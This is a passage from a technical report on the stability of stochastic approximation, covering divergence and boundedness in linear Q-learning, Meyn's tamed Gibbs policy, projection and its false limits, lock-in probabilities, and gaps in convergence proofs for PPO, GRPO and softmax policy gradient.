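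Penalising departure from a reference model does not repair this. With a KL penalty, the best policy has some finite logit difference z*, and every pair of weights with vw = z* is a stationary point, so the stationary points form a curve that extends to infinity. But under the Borkar–Meyn criterion the zeros of h must form a bounded set, as Yu and colleagues note. If there were zeros arbitrarily far out, dividing them by their norms would produce, in the limit, a zero of h_inf at distance 1 from the origin, and a solution that started there would never move. Any network whose layers can be rescaled against each other without changing its outputs has the same problem, unless some term in the objective depends on the size of the weights. Weight decay is such a term and pulls the weights toward the origin, but it does not make the drift Lipschitz.

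However, the weights need not diverge. In the two-weight example, the differential equation keeps v² − w² constant, so a solution stays bounded if its product vw converges to z*.

Whether the noise condition holds depends on the network's depth. In the two-weight network, the size of a sampled gradient grows at most in proportion to the weights, which the theorem allows. With three weights in a row and a logit difference of uvw, setting u = v = c and w = 0 gives a noise variance proportional to c⁴, while the theorem allows growth proportional only to c². The requirement that the noise have expected value zero given the past is easier to meet than in ordinary Q-learning. It holds if the developers draw prompts at random, sample fresh responses from the current model and use each batch for one plain gradient step, but not if they take further steps on the same batch.

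Even if a network met all these conditions, normally only the theorem's weaker conclusion would apply, because fine-tuning usually does not taper the learning rate to zero. That conclusion bounds the long-run mean square of the weights, provided that the learning rate is below α*. The proof shows that such a threshold exists but gives no practical way to compute it for a large model.

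## Q-learning with linear features: weights that diverge and weights that stay bounded

Most problems of practical size have too many states for a table. Linear Q-learning replaces the table with a shorter list of weights. The designer describes each state–action pair by a vector of numbers x(s, u), called its features, and the program estimates the value of the pair as the weighted sum

Q(s, u) = w₁x₁(s, u) + … + w_d x_d(s, u).

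The iterate is now the weight vector w. Each update computes the same error δ as in the tabular algorithm, the target minus the current estimate, and moves the weights along the features of the visited pair:

w ← w + a(n) δ x(s, u).

Tabular Q-learning is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. When pairs share features, an update that raises one value also raises others, possibly including the target it was moving towards.

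Whether this feedback makes the weights diverge depends on which pairs the program updates and how often. The rule that chooses actions during data collection is called the behaviour policy. Q-learning is off-policy: its target assumes the best next action, whatever the behaviour policy actually does next. Language-model training can also use samples from a policy other than the one being trained. The combination of function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping (computing estimates from other estimates) is usually called the "deadly triad". Na and Lee (2026) describe it in *R-GTD* as a fundamental source of instability.

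### A weight that grows by 8 per cent per update

In the 1990s, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state example that shows the problem using a single weight. The arithmetic for the version below is my own. The first state has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. The only action leads from the first state to the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct values are zero, and a weight of zero represents them exactly.

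Suppose that the program updates only the first state. The target is γ·2w and the current estimate is w, so

h(w) = 2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w.

With a discount of 0.9, the drift is 0.8w. Each update raises the estimate towards the target but raises the target 1.8 times as much, so the gap widens. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so w grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates.

The drift is linear, so h(cw)/c = h(w) and the drift equals its own limit at infinity. Solutions of dw/dt = 0.8w move away from the origin, so the Borkar–Meyn criterion fails. Unlike in the cubic example, the differential equation itself diverges, and the failed criterion correctly points to the drift as the cause. There is no noise, and reducing the step size to 0.01 only delays the growth: 1,000 updates, with the same total of step sizes, multiply w by about 2,890. With tapering steps of 1/(n+1), w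 still grows about 68,000-fold in a million updates and goes to infinity.

A change in the data does cure the problem. Let the second state end the episode with no further reward. An update there has target 0, estimate 2w and feature 2, so it contributes a drift of −4w. If a fraction p of the updates occur in the second state, the average drift is

(1 − p)(0.8w) − p(4w) = (0.8 − 4.8p)w,

which points towards zero when p is above one sixth. An agent that starts each episode in the first state and learns from everything it sees visits both states equally often. Its drift is −1.6w, and with small enough steps the weight shrinks to zero. The features, rewards and discount are the same as before.

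### Baird's counterexample

In the two-state example, the second state never gets an update and both states share a single weight. Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that weights can diverge without either condition. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) describes this counterexample, which has seven states and two actions. Action 0 always leads to state 7, and action 1 leads to one of states 1 to 6 with equal probability. The behaviour policy takes action 0 with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. All rewards are zero.

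The example has 14 state–action pairs and 14 weights. For action 0, the value of each state i from 1 to 6 is w₁₄ + 2w_i, and the value of state 7 is 2w₁₄ + w₇. For action 1, each value is a single weight. These features are linearly independent, so the weights can represent any table of values exactly (own check). The program also updates every pair repeatedly. Even so, Baird found that the weights diverge when the discount factor is large enough.

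The shared weight w₁₄ acts like w in the two-state example. It counts once in the values of states 1 to 6 and twice in the value of state 7, which action 0 leads to. Whenever the agent takes action 0 in one of the first six states, a large w₁₄ makes the target exceed the estimate, and the update raises w₁₄ further. Only taking action 0 in state 7 corrects this, but that accounts for just one update in 49, and with a discount of 0.99 the error there is only 1% of the estimate. The other weights also adjust, but not by enough. With zero rewards and the same discount, the 14 weights can be in fixed proportions for which the drift is about 0.13 times the weight vector (own calculation). With a step size of 0.1, weights in these proportions grow by about 1.3% per update on average.

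When action 0 has the higher value in every state, Q-learning computes every target as if the agent will take action 0 next, but the agent takes it only one time in seven.

Meyn varies this gap in simulations where state 7 has a reward of 10 and the behaviour policy is ε-greedy, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converge at a discount of 0.95 but diverge at 0.99. At 0.99, smaller values of ε restore convergence. In a run of ten million updates with ε = 0.05, the averaged weights put the value of action 0 in state 7 at about 1,003 (own arithmetic from the reported weights), close to the correct 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000.

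Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, prove that Q-learning with linear features converges under any fixed behaviour policy if the matrix that multiplies w in the drift has negative diagonal entries, each larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined. Tabular Q-learning meets this condition. In the two-state example, the matrix is the single number 2γ − 1, so the condition is γ < 1/2 (own application). Lim and Lee note that the condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows, because the rows get longer.

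### Why following the estimates pulls the weights inward

According to *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers largely believed for decades that linear Q-learning could diverge, and most positive results changed the algorithm or placed strong conditions on the features or the data. Meyn proved that the weights of the unmodified algorithm stay bounded under a suitable behaviour policy.

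The idea is easiest to see by asking whether the drift lengthens or shortens the weight vector. Write q for the estimated value of the current pair and q′ for the highest estimated value in the next state. Multiplying the drift by w gives

w·h(w) = E[rq] + γE[qq′] − E[q²],

where the averages are over the long-run distribution of the data. A negative result means that the weight vector is getting shorter. Far from the origin the reward term hardly matters, since it grows only in proportion to |w| while the other two grow with |w|². The outcome depends on how E[qq′] compares with E[q²]. In the two-state example, with updates only in the first state, q is w and q′ is 2w, so E[qq′] is twice E[q²].

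Now suppose that the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Then q′ is simply the value of the next pair that the agent visits, and in the long run it has the same distribution as q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that E[qq′] is at most E[q²], so apart from the reward term

w·h(w) ≤ −(1 − γ)E[q²].

The sampling distribution prevents targets from being systematically larger than the estimates being updated. This is essentially Van Roy's earlier argument about estimating the value of a fixed policy from data that policy generates.

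A purely greedy agent may never try some actions. E[q²] can then be zero for some non-zero weights, and the drift has no inward pull in those directions. The agent's behaviour also jumps when two actions swap rank, which makes the drift discontinuous, but the boundedness theorem requires a Lipschitz drift.

### How the temperature rule works

Meyn's policy deals with both drawbacks. With probability ε, the agent picks an action at random from a fixed distribution. Otherwise it picks action u in state s with probability proportional to exp(κ_w Q(s, u)), where

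κ_w = κ₀/|w| whenever |w| ≥ 1.

The number κ_w is an inverse temperature, so the choice is nearly greedy when κ_w is large and nearly uniform when it is small. Meyn calls this the tamed Gibbs policy, and other papers call it an ε-softmax policy with adaptive temperature.

Suppose that |w| = 1, κ₀ = 20 and two actions have values of 1 and 0.9. The softmax part picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If all weights grow 100-fold, the values become 100 and 90. With κ fixed at 20, the probability would be almost exactly 1. The temperature rule lowers κ_w to 0.2, which keeps the probability at about 0.88 (own arithmetic).

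When |w| > 1, the policy therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and so does the data distribution. The drift is h(w) = A(w)w + b(w), where the matrix A(w) also depends only on direction and b(w) comes from the rewards. As in the tabular case, the reward term vanishes under scaling, so the limit h_inf(w) = A(w)w exists and is continuous in w.

The rule also keeps the slope of the drift bounded. With a fixed κ, the agent switches between actions within a strip of weights whose width does not depend on the size of the weights. The drifts on the two sides of the strip can differ by an amount proportional to |w|, so the slope across the strip grows without limit. Under the temperature rule, the strip widens in proportion to |w|, which cancels the growth (own explanation). Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, express this as an inequality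 in which the difference between the action probabilities at two weight vectors is at most a constant times the distance between the vectors, divided by one plus the sum of their norms.

Because the policy is only approximately greedy, the argument for the inward pull needs two corrections. The softmax average of the values falls short of the maximum by at most ln(number of actions)/κ_w, which is proportional to |w|/κ₀. The resulting error in w·h(w) is proportional to |w|²/κ₀, and a large κ₀ makes it smaller than the pull. For the random actions, Meyn requires

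ε < (1 − γ)²/[(1 − γ)² + γ²].

This allows about 1.2% of actions to be random at a discount of 0.9, but only about one in 9,800 at 0.99 (own arithmetic). The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary, since Meyn's simulation of Baird's example converged with ε = 0.05 at a discount of 0.99. That simulation used the ε-greedy policy, which the boundedness theorem does not cover because the policy is discontinuous. In the same example, the inward pull near the solution weakens as ε tends to zero, which suggests that learning is slow and noisy when ε is very small.

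If ε is positive and below the threshold, κ₀ is large enough and the features are linearly independent under random behaviour, Meyn's theorem gives

lim sup |w(n)| ≤ B with probability one,

where B does not depend on the starting weights. This is stronger than bounded iterates in the usual sense, because every run eventually obeys the same bound. The theorem also shows that the drift has at least one zero, which researchers had not known in general for linear Q-learning.

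Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, compare a fixed policy with the tamed Gibbs policy in a problem with one weight, two actions and positive features. The agent minimises costs, so when the weight is negative the better action is the one with the larger feature. If the fixed policy picks actions by coin flip, the current estimate uses the feature of whichever action was picked, but the target always uses the larger feature. For some features, a negative weight then becomes ever more negative. When 10 is added to the cost of one action, the drift has two zeros, and the weight goes to minus infinity if it starts below the lower one. When 10 is subtracted instead, the drift has no zero, and the solution of the differential equation goes to minus infinity from every starting point. Under the tamed Gibbs policy, with the same features and costs, the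 drift points inward for weights of large magnitude in both cases.

Changing the costs here changes where the drift has zeros, or whether it has any. But rewards and costs disappear from the drift at infinity, so no change to them could have prevented the divergence under the coin-flip policy. Changing the behaviour policy can prevent it, because that policy helps determine the matrix that remains.

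### A rate of approach to a bounded set

Liu, Xie and Zhang study the mean square of the weights under the same policy, which is what "L²" in their title refers to. Their result does not follow from Meyn's, because weights that are bounded with probability one can still have an unbounded mean square.

The main difficulty is that each weight update changes the behaviour policy, and with it the Markov chain that produces the next observation. Earlier analyses often made the policy change much more slowly than the weights, or projected the weights onto a bounded set. Liu and colleagues instead compare the actual chain over a short stretch with a hypothetical one that keeps the policy from the start of the stretch. The inequality for the action probabilities implies that the two chains stay close even when the weights are large.

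What remains is a bound on the drift,

w·h(w) ≤ −β|w|² + C|w|,

with positive constants β and C. It leads to a recursion in which each update multiplies the mean square by roughly 1 − βa(n) and adds at most a constant times a(n). For steps proportional to 1/n, the result has the form

E|w(n)|² ≤ B₁|w(0)|²/n^k + B₂

for large n, where k is positive and proportional to the step-size constant. For steps that shrink more slowly, the first term falls faster than any power of n. In both cases the influence of the starting weights disappears but B₂ remains. The value of B₂ depends on the discount, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature.

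The drift bound explains why B₂ remains. When |w| is above C/β, the right-hand side is negative, so the weights must move inward on average. Below that radius, the bound allows drift in any direction. With β = 0.01 and C = 1, that would cover all weights shorter than 100 (own example). In the tabular case, Liu and colleagues can measure distance from the correct table instead of the origin, because the updates pull towards that table from everywhere. The mean squared error then tends to zero, but with linear features they have no such reference point.

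They also ran the algorithm ten times on a version of Baird's example, for 1,500 steps with a discount of 0.99, and the weights stayed bounded. This is weak support for the theorem, because the runs used a constant step size and the theorem assumes a decreasing one. The paper also describes every transition as leading to state 7 regardless of the action. If they generated the data that way, an agent would stay in state 7 after its first step, and the updates in the other six states that cause the divergence would almost never occur (own inference).

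### Bounded weights with the wrong answer

Weights that stay bounded may still cycle forever or converge to a poor solution. Mehta and Meyn show that a single weight converges under the tamed Gibbs policy, although the limit may differ between runs. With two weights they cannot rule out a periodic orbit, and with more weights the behaviour could be more complicated.

Mehta and Meyn also construct a problem in which the weights can converge to the wrong values even though the first feature is the correct cost estimate for every state-action pair. The problem has two states, two actions and a discount of 0.75, and the weights (1, 0) solve it exactly. The second feature is the correct estimate for another problem with different costs. Under the tamed Gibbs policy with κ₀ = 20 and ε = 0.001, the drift has two zeros that attract nearby solutions, one close to (1, 0) and the other at about (0.008,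 0.994). They ran the algorithm 500 times from the same starting weights, chosen between the two zeros, and roughly half the runs went to each.

The second solution persists because the agent rarely collects data that would contradict it. With weights near (0, 1), the agent nearly always takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The costs of the two problems differ only for the state-action pairs it avoids, so almost every observation is consistent with the wrong estimates. From state 0, the resulting policy has an expected discounted cost of about 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the best policy (own calculation from the published costs and transition probabilities).

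In this problem a fixed, fully random behaviour policy works better. It tries every action often, its drift has a single zero at (1, 0), and the weights converge there from every start. Mehta and Meyn report that no available theory explains this success. Sampling close to the greedy policy guarantees bounded weights but can miss the data that would show an estimate is wrong. Random sampling collects that data, but in other problems it lets the weights diverge. Mehta and Meyn advise running the algorithm several times, estimating the cost of each resulting policy and keeping the best one.

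## Projection onto a bounded region: what it guarantees and what it changes

Meyn's temperature rule keeps the weights of linear Q-learning bounded by changing the data, and its proof is specific to that algorithm. Projection works for any algorithm. The user chooses a closed, bounded and convex set H, and whenever an update lands outside H, the algorithm moves the iterate back:

x(n+1) = Π_H( x(n) + a(n)[h(x(n)) + M(n+1)] ),

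where Π_H(y) is the point of H nearest to y. If H is a box, which limits each parameter to an interval, projection simply cuts each coordinate back to its interval.

Projection keeps the iterates bounded by construction, as the ODE method requires. In the cubic example, with drift −x³ and steps of 0.1/(n+1), the iterates that started from 5 exploded. Projection onto [−5, 5] moves the first iterate from −7.5 to −5. The next update, with half the step, gives 1.25, and the iterates then converge to zero. The steps still have to shrink, because with a constant step of 0.1 the projected iterate jumps between 5 and −5 forever (own arithmetic).

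### The reflection term

Harold Kushner and George Yin's textbook *Stochastic Approximation and Recursive Algorithms and Applications* (2003) treats projection as an extra term in the update:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[h(x(n)) + M(n+1) + Z(n)].

Here a(n)Z(n) is the displacement that brings the iterate back to H, and it is zero if the update stayed inside. As the steps shrink, the iterates follow the equation

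dx/dt = h(x) + z.

The reflection term z is the shortest vector that stops the solution from leaving H. It is zero in the interior and on the boundary wherever the drift points inwards. If H is a box and the drift points out through one face, z cancels the drift's component perpendicular to that face, and the solution slides along the face. At a corner, z can cancel several components at once.

If the drift is continuous and the noise and step sizes satisfy the usual conditions, the projected iterates approach the limit set of this equation with probability one, and boundedness needs no separate proof. But a solution can now stop at a point where h(x) and z cancel, and h need not be zero there.

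### False limits on the boundary

Kamal names two drawbacks of projection. It can create spurious equilibria, and the bounded region H must contain the limit, which the user usually does not know in advance.

If the drift is h(x) = 10 − x and the iterates are projected onto H = [−5, 5], they converge to 5 instead of 10. The drift at 5 is still 5, but the reflection term of −5 cancels it. In this example, a larger interval such as [−20, 20] contains 10, so the projected iterates converge there.

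A set that contains the right answer can still produce a wrong one. Suppose two parameters x and y have the drift

(−2x − 6y, 0.5x + y).

Every solution of the unprojected equation spirals into the origin. Projection onto the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1 can instead hold the iterate at the corner (1, −1). The drift there is (4, −0.5), which points out of the square in both coordinates, so the reflection term cancels all of it. The corner also attracts nearby iterates. From (0.5, −0.9), two noise-free updates with a step size of 0.1 take the iterate to (0.94, −0.965) and then to the corner, where it stays (own arithmetic).

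Without projection, the solution that starts at this corner returns to the origin after x rises to about 2.8. At y = −1, the drift of y is 0.5x − 1, so y starts to recover only once x exceeds 2, but the projection keeps x at or below 1. A larger square does not help because the drift is linear. At the corner (c, −c) it is (4c, −0.5c), which points outwards for every positive c. The drift also satisfies the Borkar–Meyn criterion, so with suitable noise and decreasing step sizes, the algorithm would have converged to the origin without projection.

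False limits can also arise when the drift is the negative gradient of a loss with a single stationary point. The Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², has its minimum at (1, 1), in a curved valley. The box with x between −2 and 2 and y between 0.5 and 2 contains the minimum, but the valley leaves the box and re-enters it. Projected gradient descent started on the left side of the box can stop at about (−0.70, 0.5), on the bottom edge (own calculation).

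A convex loss f whose minimiser x* lies in H has no such false limits. If the projected equation rests at x̂, the drift there has no component towards any other point of H. In particular,

∇f(x̂)·(x* − x̂) ≥ 0.

Convexity implies that f(x*) is at least f(x̂) + ∇f(x̂)·(x* − x̂), and therefore at least f(x̂). So x̂ is a minimiser too.

For other drifts, projection is harmless if the drift points strictly inwards everywhere on the boundary, since the reflection term is then always zero. In the spiralling example, x² + 6xy + 12y² decreases along every solution at a rate equal to its own value. Projection onto the ellipse where this quantity is at most 19 is therefore harmless, even though the ellipse contains the whole square (own calculation). The shape of the set matters here, and choosing a good shape requires a Lyapunov function. But a user who knows such a function can often prove boundedness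 directly and has less need for projection.

Projection also cannot fix a drift that leads away from the correct solution. In the two-state Q-learning example with drift 0.8w, the correct weight is zero. Projection onto [−100, 100] keeps the weight bounded, but the drift still pushes it to 100 or −100, depending on its initial sign. The result depends on the user's choice of H as much as on the problem. At such a limit, the algorithm is still making corrections late in the run and their average does not tend to zero, which is an easy warning sign to record (own remark).

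### Expanding truncations

Han-Fu Chen's method of expanding truncations, set out in *Stochastic Approximation and Its Applications* (2002), replaces the fixed set with one that can grow. The user picks a restart point and an increasing sequence of bounds, such as 5, 10, 20, 40, .... If the ordinary update would keep the next iterate within the current bound, the algorithm makes that update. Otherwise it returns to the restart point and switches to the next bound. The step sizes keep shrinking through the restarts.

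Chen's theorem states that, with probability one, only finitely many restarts occur. It requires suitable noise and a Lyapunov function that decreases along solutions away from the zeros of h and is lower at the restart point than anywhere on some sphere surrounding that point. Roughly, the restarts stop because each attempt begins at the same point but takes smaller steps than the last, so it follows the differential equation more closely. The solution from the restart point stays within some fixed distance, so once the bound exceeds that distance and the steps are small enough, the iterates no longer reach the bound.

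After the last restart, the recursion is the original one, so it has no reflection term and no false limit. For h(x) = 10 − x with a restart point of zero, the iterates exceed the bound of 5 once, may exceed 10 because of noise, and then settle at 10 under a bound of 20 or more. The user does not need to know the limit in advance.

Whether the method works still depends on the drift. With drift 0.8w and a non-zero restart point, the weight grows past every bound and the restarts never stop (own example). Restarts also discard progress. For a language model, each restart would return the model to an early checkpoint, usually the reference model, and train it again at a lower learning rate.

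### Smaller steps far from the origin

Kamal's step-size adaptation avoids restarts. The algorithm divides the step a(n) by a number g(x(n)), which equals 1 inside a ball as large as the user likes. Outside the ball, g must satisfy roughly

g(x) ≥ √[(|h(x)|² + f(x))/W(x)],

where f(x) bounds the expected squared noise at x and W is a Lyapunov function with bounded second derivatives. For the drift −x³ with W = x² and no noise, the right-hand side is x², which is why dividing by 1 + x² worked earlier.

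The condition limits how much W can increase in one update. As in Vidyasagar's Lyapunov argument, any expected increase far from the origin comes from second-order terms. These are at most a constant times (a(n)/g)²(|h|² + f), and g is chosen so that this is at most a constant times a(n)²W, so the total growth is finite. The argument does not require a particular growth rate for the drift or the noise variance.

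W must tend to infinity with the distance from the origin and decrease along solutions outside some bounded set. The drift is unrestricted inside that set. The iterates then approach the set, so only finitely many steps differ from the original ones.

Dividing the update by a positive number that depends only on the current iterate changes its speed but not its direction. The differential equation keeps the same zeros and the same paths, so the division creates no false limits. The noise also keeps its mean of zero, because the algorithm fixes the divisor before it draws the noise. Gradient clipping also divides the update, but its divisor depends on the noisy update itself, so it can change the average direction.

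### Convergence without a global bound

An alternative to keeping every run bounded is to ask how likely a run is to stay near an attractor once it has come close. The lock-in probability is the chance that the iterates converge to a given attractor, given that at update n₀ they are in a bounded set B inside its domain of attraction (the starting points from which solutions lead to the attractor). *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) traces the idea to the economist W. Brian Arthur, who noticed lock-in in simple urn models. If the colour of each new ball depends on the current proportions in the urn, early chance draws can decide which colour dominates permanently. Borkar later defined lock-in quantitatively for stochastic approximation.

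The basic bound comes from the familiar division of time into windows. There is a margin δ such that an iterate that starts a window in B, and stays within δ of the solution of the differential equation, also ends the window in B. As long as this has happened in every window so far, the iterate is in a known bounded region, so the noise variance is under control. The probability that the noise breaks the margin in the next window is then at most a constant times the sum of the squared steps in that window. Adding up the windows gives

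probability of failure ≤ C·b(n₀), where b(n₀) = Σ a(m)² over m ≥ n₀.

When the step size is 1/n, b(n₀) is about 1/n₀, so a run near the attractor after a million updates is much less likely to leave than one near it after a thousand.

*On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (Kamal, 2010) gives a sharper bound. If large values of |M(n+1)|/(1 + |x(n)|) are exponentially unlikely, the probability of failure is of order exp(−c/b(n₀)^(1/4)). Earlier bounds of this kind required that ratio never to exceed a fixed limit. With steps of 1/n and all unknown constants set to 1, the sharper bound is about 0.004 at n₀ = 1,000, which is worse than the basic bound of 0.001, but at n₀ = 1,000,000 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the basic bound (own arithmetic).

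Lock-in can also lead to convergence with probability one. Iterates are called tight if, for every ε > 0, some bounded set contains x(n) with probability above 1 − ε at every n. A single run may still leave that set many times. Suppose that the attractor draws in solutions from everywhere, and take B large enough to contain both the attractor and this set. Then

P(convergence) ≥ P(x(n₀) in B) × P(convergence given x(n₀) in B).

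The first factor on the right is above 1 − ε for every n₀, and the second tends to 1 as n₀ grows. The left-hand side does not depend on n₀, so it is at least 1 − ε, and since ε was arbitrary, it is 1. A bounded mean square implies tightness, so it is enough for convergence in this setting. Kamal also shows that the iterates are tight if the equation has a Lyapunov function that grows quadratically and has bounded second derivatives.

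*Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise under verifiable conditions* (2016) extends these results by deriving a lower bound on the lock-in probability when the noise comes from a Markov chain that depends on the iterate, as it does when an agent's policy generates its own data. *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) extends them to differential inclusions, and shows that the iterates converge to a local attractor if they keep returning to a bounded neighbourhood of it, even if they are not guaranteed to stay bounded in between.

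Lock-in can happen at bad attractors as well as good ones. Noise may free an iterate from the false limit at (1, −1) early in a run, but escape becomes less likely as the steps shrink. The bounds also depend on shrinking steps. With a constant step, b(n₀) is infinite, so the bound is useless for an infinite run. For N updates at a constant rate a, the same argument gives a failure probability of at most a constant times Na², if a is small enough (own extension). For 1,000 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶, Na² is 10⁻⁹. However, the constant depends on the noise variance and on δ, and both are unknown for a large model.

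### An algorithm that stays in its own box

Some algorithms stay in a bounded set without projection. Tabular Q-learning with discounting is one example, by the short argument about weighted averages. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of argument for a case where the iterates must also stay away from zero.

Their risk-averse agent minimises the expected value of exp(−(θ/γ) × total discounted reward) rather than maximising expected total reward, which gives bad outcomes a very large weight. In one example, a risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 per step forever, while a safe action earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.917 and the safe one 0.826 under ordinary Q-learning. Under the exponential criterion with θ = 0.1, the risky action is worth about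 −47.6 and the safe one 0.

One of their two algorithms keeps a table of positive numbers x(s, u), where low values are good, and makes the update

x(s, u) ← (1 − α)x(s, u) + α exp(−θr/γ)[min_b x(s′, b)]^γ.

Let R be the largest absolute value of the reward, and let L = θR/(γ(1 − γ)). If every entry lies between exp(−L) and exp(L), the logarithm of the new target has absolute value at most θR/γ + γL = L, so the target lies in the same interval. Any weighted average of the target and the old entry does too, so the table stays in the interval if it starts there and every step size is between 0 and 1. With the numbers in the example, the interval runs from about 0.000015 to 67,000 (own arithmetic).

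The lower limit matters because the slope of x^γ becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so the drift is not Lipschitz there and the Borkar–Meyn theorem does not apply directly. Inside the interval the drift is Lipschitz. Thoppe and colleagues also show that solutions of the limiting equation never leave the same set, so no reflection term is necessary, and the iterates converge to the correct table. A similar induction proves that their second algorithm, which uses two tables and two step sizes, stays bounded. The argument works only if each update replaces an entry with a weighted average of numbers in a known interval, which a gradient step on a neural network's weights does not do.

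### Boundedness in recent proofs for PPO and GRPO

Two recent papers apply the ODE method to algorithms from the PPO and GRPO family. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) trains two language-model policies to fill in tax forms. A generator proposes a value for a line, and a verifier objects or stays silent. If the verifier objects, the generator keeps or revises its answer. Each policy learns from its own rewards through a GRPO-style update with a KL penalty. *OID-PPO* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO to arrange furniture in a room. Its policy is a small network rather than a language model, but its theorem is a convergence claim for PPO.

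| | Yu and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for boundedness | Assumption of a compact parameter domain or projection | Smoothness on compact sets, plus an appeal to Borkar–Meyn theory |
| Reflection term in the limiting equation | None | None |
| Step sizes in the theorem | Robbins–Monro | Robbins–Monro, through a decaying learning rate |
| Learning rates in the experiments | 0.00001, no decay listed | 0.0001 (policy) and 0.001 (value model), no decay listed |
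| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam |
| Projection in the described training | None | None |

The critique-revision paper lists boundedness, smoothness, noise, step sizes and bias as separate conditions and calls them standard, but it does not derive them for the language models in question. The bias condition is demanding because it requires the bias from old samples and from normalising rewards within a group, multiplied by the step sizes, to have a finite sum. The step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, so a bias that stays above a positive constant violates the condition.

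The compactness assumption also does not fully justify the theorem's conclusion. If the algorithm projects its iterates, the limiting equation should contain a reflection term, but the paper's equation contains only the two players' gradients. The theorem's conclusion, that both gradients are zero at every isolated, asymptotically stable limit point, follows when the limit is in the interior of the set but not when it is on the boundary.

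The spiralling drift is an example of such a game. One player changes x to increase −x² − 6xy, and the other changes y to increase xy/2 + y²/2. Without projection both parameters go to zero, but with projection onto the square they can stop at (1, −1), where neither gradient is zero (own example). The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because when x = 0 the second player gains by moving y away from zero. Yu and colleagues allow for this second problem by claiming only stationarity and treating local optimality as a further condition.

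Projection would hardly have mattered in the experiments, which lasted at most 30 training steps. Adam can move a weight by at most about 7.3 times the learning rate per update, so if each step was one update, no trained weight moved by more than about 0.002, apart from weight decay. Weight decay shrank each weight by only one ten-millionth per update (both figures are own calculations, with Adam's usual constants). Projection onto a box with a modest margin around the starting weights would never have changed the weights. The theorem, however, describes the limit of infinitely many updates with shrinking step sizes, and the paper acknowledges that it does not guarantee an equilibrium after finitely many. The theorem therefore does not support the experimental result, a rise in test accuracy from 0.41 to 0.53 for the smaller model.

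A more serious problem is that the proof in *OID-PPO* cites Borkar–Meyn theory for convergence with probability one without computing the drift at infinity or checking its stability. The proof relies on a constant bound on the gradient and a decaying learning rate. If the gradient were bounded over the whole parameter space, h(cx)/c would tend to zero for every x. The drift at infinity would then be zero everywhere, so the origin would not be asymptotically stable and the Borkar–Meyn criterion would fail (own argument).

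The gradient bound is plausible only on a bounded set. The policy draws furniture positions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the network. For a sampled position a, the derivative of the log-density with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Its typical size is 1/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero (own calculation). Justifying the gradient bound therefore requires bounded parameters, for which the proof gives no independent argument. Projection would bound the parameters, but with the same reflection term and the same possibility of false limits as before.

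Yoon and colleagues also argue that the negative of the clipped objective is a Lyapunov function, because it decreases along solutions of the gradient equation. This would help establish boundedness if the function tended to infinity with the size of the parameters, but they do not prove that it does. For example, the gradient of the objective tanh θ never exceeds 1 and the objective rises along every solution, yet θ goes to infinity (own example). PPO's clipped objective also compares the current policy with the one that collected the latest batch, so the supposed Lyapunov function changes whenever the algorithm collects new data.

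## Softmax policy gradient: the policy converges while the logits grow without limit

Expected reward under a softmax policy with two actions has the same shape as tanh θ, which has a bounded gradient and approaches its upper limit only as θ goes to infinity. As training makes the better action more probable, the policy converges but its logits grow without limit. Every successful run therefore violates the assumption that the iterates are bounded, so a convergence proof has to bound a different quantity.

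### One decision with two actions

Suppose a policy makes a single decision between two actions whose average rewards differ by D > 0, a problem known as a bandit. Let z be the logit of the better action minus the logit of the other, so the better action has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). All calculations for this two-action model are this report's own derivations.

Expected reward is the worse action's average reward plus pD. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so gradient ascent on z has the drift

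h(z) = p(1 − p)D.

If the two logits are separate parameters, z moves twice as fast, which is equivalent to doubling the learning rate.

The factor p(1 − p) is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls roughly like exp(−|z|) on both sides. It is positive everywhere, so the differential equation dz/dt = h(z) has no equilibrium. z rises without limit, and p approaches 1 without reaching it.

Since p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), the equation has an exact solution. From a start at z = 0,

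2z + e^z − e^(−z) = Dt.

For large t the term e^z dominates the left-hand side, so z is approximately ln(Dt). The next table uses D = 1.

| Time | z | Probability of the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 6.89 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

Each tenfold increase in time adds about 2.3 to z. The shortfall in expected reward, D(1 − p), is about 1/t.

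The drift is just as weak when z is large and negative. A policy that starts at z = −10, where it almost always picks the wrong action, takes about 22,000 units of time to reach z = 0.

### Convergence without the Borkar–Meyn criterion

The drift never exceeds D/4, and h_inf is zero everywhere for any bounded drift, so the Borkar–Meyn criterion fails. The criterion also failed for pure noise with no drift, where the iterates stayed bounded. Here the iterates go to infinity, which is why the policy converges to the best action.

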